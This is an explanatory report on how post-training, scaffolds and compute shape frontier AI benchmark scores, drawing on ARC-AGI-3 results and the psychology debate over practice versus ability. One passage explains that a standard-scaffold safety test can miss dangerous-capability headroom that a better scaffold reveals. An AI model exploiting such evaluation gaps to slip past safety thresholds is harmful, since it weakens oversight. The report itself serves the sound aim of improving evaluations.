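# Separating base capability from task-specific tuning in evaluations of frontier AI models

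## What is base capability, and why does a test score not show it?

Base capability is what an AI model can do, or what users can readily get it to do, because of pretraining, the first stage of its training. Companies and governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and report the results as scores. A score reflects base capability, but also later training, which may have prepared the model for exactly the kind of task on the test, and the software that the testers ran around the model. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades in trying to tell how much of a chess master's or violinist's skill comes from general ability and how much from practice.

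The same model can score very differently on a test depending on the software run around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no rules and no stated goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% with the standard software that the test's organisers, ARC Prize, run around every company's model. The choice of software also changes which model leads. On the standard software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 has 100%, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and Argon has 97.46%.

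### How developers build a model and testers run it

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text and code. This sets the network's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and produces the base model. For any opening text x, the base model gives a probability to every possible continuation y. Li and Liu (2026) write this probability as p₀(y|x) in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Given an exam question, the base model may continue with an answer or with another exam question, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

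Everything after that is post-training, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect demonstrations, each a prompt x with a good response y, and adjust the weights to make −log p(y|x) as small as possible on average. In plain terms, the good responses become more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and a reward function R(x, y) grades them, for instance by running the code that the model wrote. Trainers then usually maximise

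average of R(x, y) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here q is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the pretrained model it started as. The larger β is, the less the reward can move q away from that model. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model's weights, usually for a particular kind of task. A developer can fine-tune a model for the format of a well-known test.

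Users almost never deal with a model's weights alone. They use the model through a scaffold, which many sources call a harness. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control loop that decides when to call the model again. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, but on ARC-AGI-3 its handling of memory greatly affected the score. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much output.

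A more elaborate scaffold raised the same model's score further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and use the program to plan its moves. The model scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that gain came from extra attempts. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result.

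A test score also depends on how much computation the model uses when answering. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and testers can let it try a problem many times. Most developers offer a setting for reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically flatten as thinking time grows.

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Its opposite is direct evaluation, in which testers do nothing to prepare the model for the test.

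### The score as a function of its parts

The ingredients fit in one line:

score = F(P, T, S, C; B)

P is pretraining, T is post-training, S is the scaffold and C is the computation used when answering. B is the benchmark, including its tasks, its scoring rule and any leak of its tasks into the training data. F is not a sum, so an evaluator can't isolate what P contributed by subtracting the contributions of T, S and C. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, once with the standard scaffold and once with an adapted one that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

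| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The adapted scaffold adds 80.5 points at low reasoning effort and 35.9 at maximum effort, so no single number describes its effect. The effect of reasoning also varies with the scaffold. Going from no effort to maximum effort adds 27.5 points on the standard scaffold and 1.9 on the adapted one. A ceiling accounts for some of this, since a score of 97% has little room to rise, but it doesn't explain why the standard scaffold's score dips at low effort.

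The 99.9% score required both the newer weights and the better scaffold. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Next Web article based on these figures, gives the scaffold too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%. That was on the public games, which appear to be easier for it than ARC Prize's semi-private set, since on the standard scaffold it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. GPT-6 Astra, with comparable memory, never scored below 96% on the semi-private games.

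Training and scaffold also depend on each other. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as a conversation grows, so a scaffold that discards it removes something their training relied on. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that ARC Prize defended its choice by saying official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard score is useful for comparing models on one minimal interface but is a poor estimate of the most that any of them can do. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

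An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a university group, can see and change only some of the ingredients. With a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator can neither see nor change P, because developers seldom release the base model or the data. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. T is only slightly more accessible. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the GPT-6.2 models do not support it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

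Evaluators have more control over the scaffold, which they can write themselves, though part of its operation may be hidden from them. The adapted scaffold, for example, carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. Evaluators can choose C from the available settings, within their budget. The maximum-effort run on the standard scaffold cost $26,098. They fully control only B. ARC Prize uses that control to limit leaks, and its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), restricts state-of-the-art claims to hidden task sets.

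Developers can change much more of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) removed parts of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compressed the rest to fit limited hardware. Frieder then built a scaffold that records confirmed and rejected rules in files, and for one entry in each competition used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. The best entry scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

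### Three meanings of base capability

People who ask about a model's base capability may have any of three quantities in mind, and the answers can lie far apart.

The simplest measure of base capability is what the base model outputs unaided. A tester gives it the question, takes one answer and marks it. This takes little effort and needs no further assumptions, but a low mark is hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may have continued the text with something other than an answer.

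A more generous measure is what the base model can produce within a stated sampling budget. The usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%, so a claim about capability has to state how many attempts the model was allowed. Language models give some probability to nearly every string of text, so with unlimited attempts almost anything would count as a capability. Li and Liu therefore use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a pass@10 of about 94%, so a high pass@k is evidence of capability only when guessing is unlikely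 to succeed.

Another measure is potential, the score a model reaches after a fixed, standard amount of preparation. An evaluator gives every model the same training for a test before comparing their scores, a procedure called train-before-test. This removes much of the advantage of a model whose developer had already trained it on the test's format. But the result depends on the amount of training. A few hundred practice examples may teach a model only how to format its answers, while a few million may teach it the subject.

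Suppose a base model solves 1% of a set of problems on the first try, 63% within a hundred tries, and 50% on the first try after brief fine-tuning. Someone who wants to use the base model as it is needs the first figure, while someone worried about what a determined stranger could do with its weights needs the other two. Researchers have measured all three quantities in real models, and later sections describe their experiments.

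### Correlation and variance explained

Research on human expertise reports most of its findings as correlations, and so does some of the work on AI benchmarks. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. Suppose five pianists have practised for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 thousand hours, and a jury gives them 60, 50, 65, 55 and 70 marks in that order. More practice tends to go with higher marks, but the relationship is loose, with a correlation of 0.5.

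Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in performance that a predictor accounts for statistically. Here it is 0.25, or 25%. The average mark is 60, and the squared distances of the five marks from that average add up to 250. The best straight line through the data predicts marks of 55, 57.5, 60, 62.5 and 65. The squared distances of the actual marks from those predictions add up to 187.5, which is 25% less.

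The 25% describes differences among these five pianists, not the share of any one pianist's skill that came from practice. If all five had practised for 3,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variance, even though none of them could have played a note without it. The correlation also doesn't establish that practice caused the differences in skill, since gifted players may practise more because they enjoy being good.

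The same mistake is easy to make when applying the statistic to AI. Among the twelve GPT-6 Astra scores in the table above, the choice of scaffold explains about 85% of the variance. The weights explain none of it, because all twelve runs used the same weights. If half of those runs had used a much weaker model, the weights would explain a good deal of the variance, even though Astra would work exactly as before. So a statement that training or scaffolding "explains" some percentage of the variance in scores holds only for the models and conditions included in the calculation.

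### Dangerous-capability thresholds

The distinction matters because developers tie safety measures to test results. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in a harmful domain at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. It had found two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws not yet known to the software's makers, in OpenAI's internal tests.

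ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous skill, but its scores illustrate how a safety evaluation could miss one. Suppose a test of a hazardous skill had a danger threshold of 80%, with the same scores. An evaluator runs GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on a standard scaffold, gets 62.7%, and judges the model safe. A user with a better scaffold then gets 98.6% from the same weights. The 36-point difference is headroom, the further gain that tuning or scaffolding could draw from a model after testing. An evaluator who has only the lower score cannot tell whether the headroom is 36 points or none.

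This raises two questions. Can the methods psychologists developed to distinguish ability from the effects of practice in people also separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and scaffold on a model's score? To the extent they can, what should developers and regulators do differently when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

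## What did the dispute over practice and ability in human experts find?

Psychologists have tried for more than thirty years to separate the effects of practice from those of ability in human experts, mostly by comparing people who differ in both. Much of the argument goes back to a study of violin students that Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer published in 1993 as *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*.

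### The Berlin violinists

Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin nominated violin students who might have careers as international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers matched these ten by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department, and with ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students mostly went on to teach. All thirty estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week in fifteen-minute blocks, which let the researchers check the estimates.

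By age 18, the best violinists had practiced alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. All three groups had started at about age eight, so an earlier start does not explain the gap. The students' estimates of their practice in a typical current week correlated 0.74 with their diaries but were about five hours too high. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, almost the same as the best students' average.

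Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice could largely account for individual differences in performance, even among experts. They rejected any important role for innate ability apart from height and body size.

Deliberate practice meant activities that a teacher designs for one student to carry out between lessons. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) later set out four conditions. A qualified teacher works with the student individually and decides what to improve. The student can hold the goal in mind, such as how a passage should sound. The exercise gives immediate feedback, and the student can repeat it, revising each attempt. Performing, competing and playing for fun fall outside the definition because they offer few chances to work on a weakness. For example, a baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour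 game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

The Berlin interviewers, however, asked about practicing alone, not about who had designed the practice. Much of the later argument comes from this mismatch between the definition and the measure.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists, 13 in each group, at the Cleveland Institute of Music and a neighbouring university. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups. Nothing in the Berlin report indicates such a precaution, so interviewers there could have influenced the answers unintentionally. In Cleveland the best violinists had practised 8,224 hours by age 18, the good ones 9,844 and the less accomplished ones 4,558. The difference between the best and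 the good was not statistically significant. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin.

Those two percentages are not quite comparable. The Berlin figure compares the top two groups combined with the third, while the Cleveland figure compares all three separately. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval around the 26% runs from 3% to 44%. The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions, 8.4 on average against 1.2, so they may have been a more accomplished group. The replication gives good reason to doubt that hours of practice separate the best violinists from the good ones, but it found the same wide gap as the original between those two groups and the third.

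### Eighty-eight studies and a quarrel over definitions

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) screened 9,331 articles and pooled the results of 88 studies in a meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*. The studies provided 157 correlations between practice and performance, from 11,135 people. The meta-analysis counted any structured activity intended to improve performance as deliberate practice, whether a teacher or the performer had designed it. The average correlation was 0.35, so practice explained about 12% of the variance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and the revised figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) differ only slightly.

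| Domain | Variance explained, 2014 | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All domains | 12% | 14% |

Practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%). The very low figures for education and professions are harder to interpret. Many of the education studies related hours of study to the grade in a single course, and those hours exclude the students' more than ten years of earlier schooling. Macnamara and colleagues themselves suggested that differences in prior knowledge might have lowered these correlations.

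Ericsson and Harwell objected that the meta-analysis had mostly measured something other than deliberate practice. In one of the studies, which asked athletes about many activities, international-level athletes had spent eight times as many hours in individual coaching as state-level athletes. The state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television. The meta-analysis combined all these activities into one estimate, so the television hours offset some of the coaching hours.

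They therefore went through the same 157 correlations and kept only those that met three conditions. The study had to measure performance that a person could reproduce, such as a race time or a tournament rating, rather than a course grade or a coach's opinion. The practice had to aim at the skill that the study tested. The hours had to be solitary or under individual supervision, which ruled out team training. The 14 remaining correlations averaged 0.54, which corresponds to 29% of the variance, about twice the earlier figure.

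The stricter selection is reasonable in principle, since a theory about one kind of practice should be tested on that kind, but how Ericsson and Harwell made it is open to doubt. The correlations were already published when they chose among them, so the results could have influenced the choice. Hambrick and colleagues also point out that Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in 2014, including several he had earlier cited in support of his theory. Seven of the eight correlations that Ericsson and Harwell classed as deliberate practice came from those rejected studies.

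Their own results also weaken the case for the strict definition. They separated deliberate practice from what they call purposeful practice, in which people work alone towards a specific goal without a teacher's regular guidance. The average correlation was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, and the difference was not significant. Fourteen correlations are too few to detect a modest difference, but the Cleveland study found a similar result. In that study, teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance in skill, slightly less than solitary practice did. So there is little evidence that hours of practice are a better predictor of who plays well when a teacher designs the practice, as the strict definition requires.

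### From 29% to 61%

Ericsson and Harwell then adjusted their figure for measurement error. People misremember how much they practised ten years ago, and one tournament is a rough guide to a player's strength. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation. Psychologists describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, roughly the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing, and correct for error with this formula:

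corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

Ericsson and Harwell assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for recalled practice and 0.8 for performance. The corrected correlation is then 0.54 / √0.48, or 0.78. Squaring it gives an estimate that practice would explain 61% of the variance in performance if researchers could measure both without random error.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Hambrick and colleagues note that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of recalled practice at 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.8 for both measures, the same correlation of 0.54 gives 46%, and with 0.9 for both it gives 36%. A fair comparison also requires applying the same correction to both sides' results. With the reliabilities that Ericsson and Harwell chose, the revised 2014 meta-analysis's average correlation of 0.38 gives about 30% instead of 14%.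 The choice of studies therefore roughly doubles the figure, and the correction roughly doubles it again, which accounts for the difference between 14% and 61%.

The estimates for music alone are closer together. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick, 2018) cites a separate meta-analysis by Platz and colleagues that put the corrected share at 37%. The music studies in the 2014 meta-analysis give 42% if both measures have a reliability of 0.7.

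The formula works only if the errors are random. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, suggest that people may estimate their past practice partly from their present skill, as when a strong player concludes that she must have worked hard. This error raises the correlation, and the correction then raises it further. The 2014 meta-analysis hints at this: practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in those that used questionnaires, and 5% in those where people or computers logged the hours as they happened. The studies also used different tasks, so faulty memory may not fully explain the drop.

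A second adjustment concerns who is in the sample. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, found that practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell reply that this is to be expected from restriction of range, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only similar people.

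Studying only top performers can greatly weaken the measured link between practice and performance, even if practice helps each athlete just as much. If the two correlate at 0.5 in a broad group, performance accounts for 25 of every 100 units of variance in practice. Among top performers whose results are spread half as widely, those 25 units shrink to 6.25, because variance depends on the square of the spread, while the other 75 stay the same. Practice and performance then share 6.25 / 81.25, or about 8%, of their variance. The spread would have to fall to about a sixth of its original size to bring that figure down to 1%.

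Restriction of range could therefore account for much of the result in elite athletes. But it does not fully reconcile that result with the original theory, because Ericsson and colleagues claimed in 1993 that practice was closely related to performance even among the elite. Ericsson and Harwell argue that all the studies restrict the range, since even amateur chess players need many tournament games to get a rating, and that correlations in the whole population would be larger. That is true, but including people who had never played chess would make practice look decisive for a trivial reason. Neither side can show that one group is the right one to study.

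### What the unexplained variance contains

Even the 61% estimate leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. That remainder includes everything the researchers did not measure, and much of that also concerns practice. Some sports scientists have nonetheless attributed it to talent, citing it as support for a large genetic role in elite sport.

Total hours of practice do not measure how people practised. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study of expert pianists in which the older players had practised for an average of 57,739 hours and the younger ones for 17,927, yet the older players performed no better. Much of their later practice only maintained skills they already had, and practice over the last ten years predicted performance better than the lifetime total. In another study, researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising alone. The children played through their pieces a few times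 without noticing their mistakes, and hardly improved.

In a survey of a Buenos Aires chess club, masters had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level. Hambrick and colleagues take this nearly eightfold range as a sign that factors other than practice must matter, but Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of these players had spent years playing socially, with little serious study. A more detailed practice history improves predictions of chess ratings. Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a key chess study in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* and found that a larger set of practice variables accounted for more than half of the variance in ratings, even without a correction for measurement error.

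Factors other than practice and ability may also explain some of the differences in skill. In two studies, chess players who started younger had higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for hours of practice. Teaching, health and money may matter too. Ability may account for a good part of the remaining differences, but researchers can show that only by measuring it.

### Practice and ability in one equation

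Once a study measures both, a regression can predict performance from the two together. The calculation is short, and its result is easy to misread. Take a group in which performance correlates 0.5 with practice and 0.4 with ability, while practice and ability correlate 0.3 with each other. On its own, practice explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in performance, and ability explains 0.4², or 16%. The sum of 41% is too high, because the two predictors overlap. Together they explain

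R² = (0.5² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.29 / 0.91 ≈ 32%

Practice adds 16 percentage points (32 − 16) to a prediction from ability alone, while ability adds 7 (32 − 25) to a prediction from practice alone.

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Unique to practice | 16% |
| Unique to ability | 7% |
| Shared by both | 9% |
| Explained by neither | 68% |

Either predictor can account for the shared 9% equally well, so two researchers can analyze the same data correctly and credit practice and ability differently, depending on which they enter first. Entering practice first credits it with 25% and ability with 7%, which makes practice look more than three times as important. Entering ability first credits each with 16%.

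To assign the shared part correctly, we would need to know why practice and ability go together, and at least three explanations fit these numbers. Able children may choose to practise more, practice may raise scores on the ability test, or wealthy families may pay for both music lessons and good schools.

The total effects of practice and ability depend on whether ability leads people to practise or practice raises ability. With ability held constant, an extra standard deviation of practice (a unit of how widely people differ) is associated with 0.42 standard deviations of performance. With practice held constant, the figure for ability is 0.27. If ability leads people to practise, it also affects performance through practice, and its total effect rises to 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.42, or 0.40. If practice raises ability instead, the total effect of practice is 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 0.50, while that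 of ability stays at 0.27. Further statistical analysis of the same three correlations cannot determine which case is correct.

The shared part can be negative, so it is not really an amount of anything. If the most able people practised less, so that practice and ability correlated at −0.3, the same formula would give a shared part of −17%.

A poor measure of practice can also make ability look more important than it is, even in a study that controls for practice. If recalled practice has a reliability of only 0.6, as Ericsson and Harwell assume, and the other two measures are perfect, correcting for the error raises the part unique to practice from 16% to 28% and cuts the part unique to ability from 7% to under 3%.

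### Working memory and intelligence

Meinz and Hambrick (2010) ran such a regression on sight-reading, in which a musician plays an unfamiliar piece without rehearsal. Their 57 pianists ranged from near-beginners to people with more than 30,000 hours of practice. The pianists also took tests of working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Practice explained about 45% of the variance in sight-reading, including any it shared with working memory, and working memory on its own explained about a further 7%. According to Macnamara and colleagues, working memory mattered as much for pianists with thousands of hours of practice as for beginners.

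Ericsson and Harwell set aside Meinz and Hambrick's study of sight-reading because most pianists train to perform rehearsed pieces. They cite a study of sixteen pianists in which sight-reading correlated 0.63 with hours spent accompanying other musicians, but only 0.32 with hours of deliberate practice. Meinz and Hambrick may therefore have counted the wrong hours, in which case some of the differences in skill they attributed to working memory could be due to practice they didn't measure. Their result is still evidence that a general ability can help experienced musicians with an unrehearsed task, but it is weaker evidence about the performances for which they train.

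Vaci, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2019), in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, followed 90 Austrian chess players over their careers instead of comparing them at one moment. All had taken intelligence tests. Chess suits this kind of study because official ratings record every player's strength over decades. An average club player has about 1,600 points and a grandmaster at least 2,500, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*. Both intelligence and practice were associated with higher ratings, and the two interacted, so that with the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and lost less in old age. According to the University of Graz's *Wer gewinnt das Spiel der Könige*, numerical intelligence helped most, visual-spatial thinking hardly helped at all, and intelligence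 could not replace practice.

This kind of interaction undermines the split in the table above, which treats practice and ability as separate contributions that add up. If an hour of practice improves one player more than another, no fixed share of skill can be attributed to practice, just as no single number described the scaffold's effect on ARC-AGI-3.

Ericsson and Harwell doubt that intelligence matters among top performers. They cite a meta-analysis in which scores on ability tests correlated with chess skill among beginners and weaker players, but not significantly among highly skilled ones. In their account, experts come to rely on chess-specific knowledge and mental representations instead of general ability. That may be right, but highly skilled players also differ less from one another than players in general do, and this restriction of range could hide an effect of intelligence.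 Ericsson and Harwell point out that restriction of range could hide the effect of practice in elite athletes, but they do not mention that it could do the same for intelligence in strong chess players.

### What identical twins add

Twin studies offer some help with the shared variance. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If pairs of both kinds grow up in equally similar homes, any extra resemblance between identical twins points to genes. A common estimate of heritability, the share of the variance in a group that goes with genetic differences, is

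heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If the correlation were 0.70 for identical twins and 0.45 for fraternal twins, for example, heritability would be about 50%. Researchers can also compare identical twins who practised different amounts. Neither genes nor a shared childhood can explain a difference in skill between them, so if practice improves the skill, the twin who practised more should score higher.

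Mosing and colleagues (2014) used both methods on more than 10,000 Swedish twins. The twins reported how much they had practised music over their lives and took a test of their ability to tell apart rhythms, melodies and pitches. Practice correlated 0.18 to 0.36 with the scores, but within identical pairs, the twin who had practised more did no better on the test. Practice was also partly heritable, with estimates of 40% to 70%. Mosing and colleagues concluded that much the same genes influence both musical ability and the inclination to practise, and that practice may have no causal effect on the ability they tested. If so, the variance that practice and ability share would be attributable mostly to ability.

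The study's weak point is its test, which measured whether the twins could tell two pitches apart, not what a violinist spends thousands of hours learning. The result does not suggest that anyone could play a concerto without practice. According to Ericsson and Harwell, Mosing and colleagues acknowledged that a different measure, such as success in the musical world, might have given a different answer. Very few of the twins had become professional musicians, and Ericsson and Harwell report that they repeatedly asked for a separate analysis of those few but did not receive one.

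Errors of memory also make comparisons within twin pairs less reliable than comparisons between unrelated people. If recalled practice has a reliability of 0.7 and the reports of identical twins correlate 0.5, the difference between two twins has a reliability of only (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. That would make a real effect of practice look smaller, but it should not have hidden a large effect in a sample this large.

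Heritability also depends on the group studied, so an estimate from people who mostly play a little, or not at all, may not hold for people who train for decades. Ericsson and Harwell describe identical twins, one a track coach who ran marathons and the other a truck driver who seldom exercised. After thirty years, the runner's maximum oxygen uptake was over 20% higher than his brother's, and he had far more of the muscle fibres that suit endurance. A researcher who measured only the runner might have mistaken both traits for natural gifts.

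### Where the two camps still differ

Both camps accept that expertise requires long training, that training can produce enormous gains, and that genes matter at least for traits such as height. Some of their disagreement comes from asking different questions. Ericsson wanted to know how far the best training can take a person, while Hambrick and Macnamara want to know why people differ in skill. Hambrick and colleagues show that these questions can have different answers. Everyone in a group may improve with practice while those who practise most remain the weakest, for instance because slow learners put in more hours.

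The two sides still disagree about what counts as deliberate practice. Hambrick and colleagues list passages in which Ericsson says a teacher must design it and others in which he says performers may design it themselves. They argue that nobody can test a theory whose central term keeps changing. Ericsson and Harwell concede that the 1993 article caused confusion by naming only one kind of practice, but they maintain that the strict meaning was there from the start. The evidence so far favours Hambrick's side on this point, since practice with a teacher has not predicted skill better than solitary work towards a clear goal.

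The camps disagree about how much weight to give the existing studies of ability. Hambrick and colleagues think these studies justify models that combine practice with intelligence, working memory, starting age and genes. Ericsson and Harwell reply that a correlation cannot show whether general ability causes long training or results from it. They would prefer to follow individual performers for years, recording each practice session and the change in performance that follows. Such records would replace faulty memories of practice, but performers would still choose how much to practise, and only experiments that assign the training can remove that choice.

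## Which experiments separate trained skill from general ability in people?

Psychologists who assign the training themselves know how many hours each person spent and what the lessons contained. They can then test whether a gain carries over to new material, or whether two groups still differ after the same lessons. These questions are narrower than how much of a skill comes from practice and how much from ability, which such experiments do not answer.

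### Digits, letters and scrambled chessboards

Digit span is the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once, usually at a rate of one per second. Most adults have a span of about seven. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that one student, whom they called S.F., raised his span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of laboratory practice.

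*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a man who practiced recalling lists of digits. Practice might have enlarged his short-term memory, in which case he should have remembered longer lists of anything, or it might have taught him a skill that worked only with digits. After three months of training, the researchers switched him to letters for one session, and his span dropped to about six consonants.

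S.F.'s descriptions of his method explain the drop. He was a good long-distance runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no plausible time, he treated it as an age or a date. This trick alone could not have taken him to 79 digits, because seven groups of four make only 28. He also decided before each trial how to divide the sequence, and he arranged the groups in a hierarchy with no more than four together at one level.

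Two other people practised the same task. The researchers taught S.F.'s system to one of them, who was also a runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where S.F. had been at that stage. The other worked out her own system of dates and times of day over about a hundred hours, but never planned her groups in advance and got stuck at about 18 digits. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1987) later taught a similar skill to two more people. One reached 80 digits after 70 sessions, at a slower pace of one digit every five seconds. The other reached 90 after 86 sessions, but the digits had to fit dates that the learner knew. Only the speed of coding and retrieving the digits required long practice.

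Changing the material shows how far a gain depends on what the person practised. The result is easier to interpret when the gain disappears than when it carries over. If S.F.'s letter span had risen too, his short-term memory might have grown, or he might have found a way to code letters. The design also assumes that letters and digits are about equally hard to remember without training, which is plausible here because his span for each was six or seven without a system.

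The letter test was a single session, held long before S.F. reached 79 digits, so it can't by itself rule out that his capacity grew later. Other evidence makes that unlikely. Chase and Ericsson found that he never coded more than five digits as one unit, even at the end. Ericsson (1988) reports in *Skilled Memory and Expertise* that demanding tasks between hearing and recalling the digits had almost no effect, although they should have wiped out anything in short-term memory, so S.F. was evidently storing the digits in long-term memory. None of this shows how much his general ability helped him learn the skill, since that would require comparing many learners.

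In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but the advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember each group as a unit. Richman (1995) substantially revised this account in a computer model that also reproduces how a trained expert recalls long strings of digits.

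The scrambled-board test separates knowledge of chess from good general visual memory. It does not show why masters acquired that knowledge. They chose their own training, so people with better general memories might have learned the patterns faster or stayed with the game longer.

### The same training for young and old

When a younger person outscores an older one on a test, it is hard to tell whether the younger person has greater capacity or more familiarity with such tests. Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Ausbildung zum Gedaechtniskuenstler*, proposed studying the underlying abilities by training people and measuring how much they could improve, an approach their Berlin group called "testing the limits."

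Some experiments used a memory technique called the method of loci. The learner memorises a fixed route of landmarks and forms an image that links each new word to the next landmark, such as an umbrella hanging from a city gate. To recall the list, the learner mentally retraces the route and turns each image back into a word. Without the technique, people usually recall fewer than ten words in the right order.

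Kliegl, Smith and Baltes (1990), in *On the locus and process of magnification of age differences*, taught the method of loci to 18 young and 19 older adults over 20 sessions, using lists of 30 words. Both groups improved, but the gap between them widened, first when the words came slowly and later at five seconds per word. The same researchers had already found, in *Testing-the-limits and the study of adult age differences in cognitive plasticity* (1989), that training left hardly any overlap between the scores of young and older adults.

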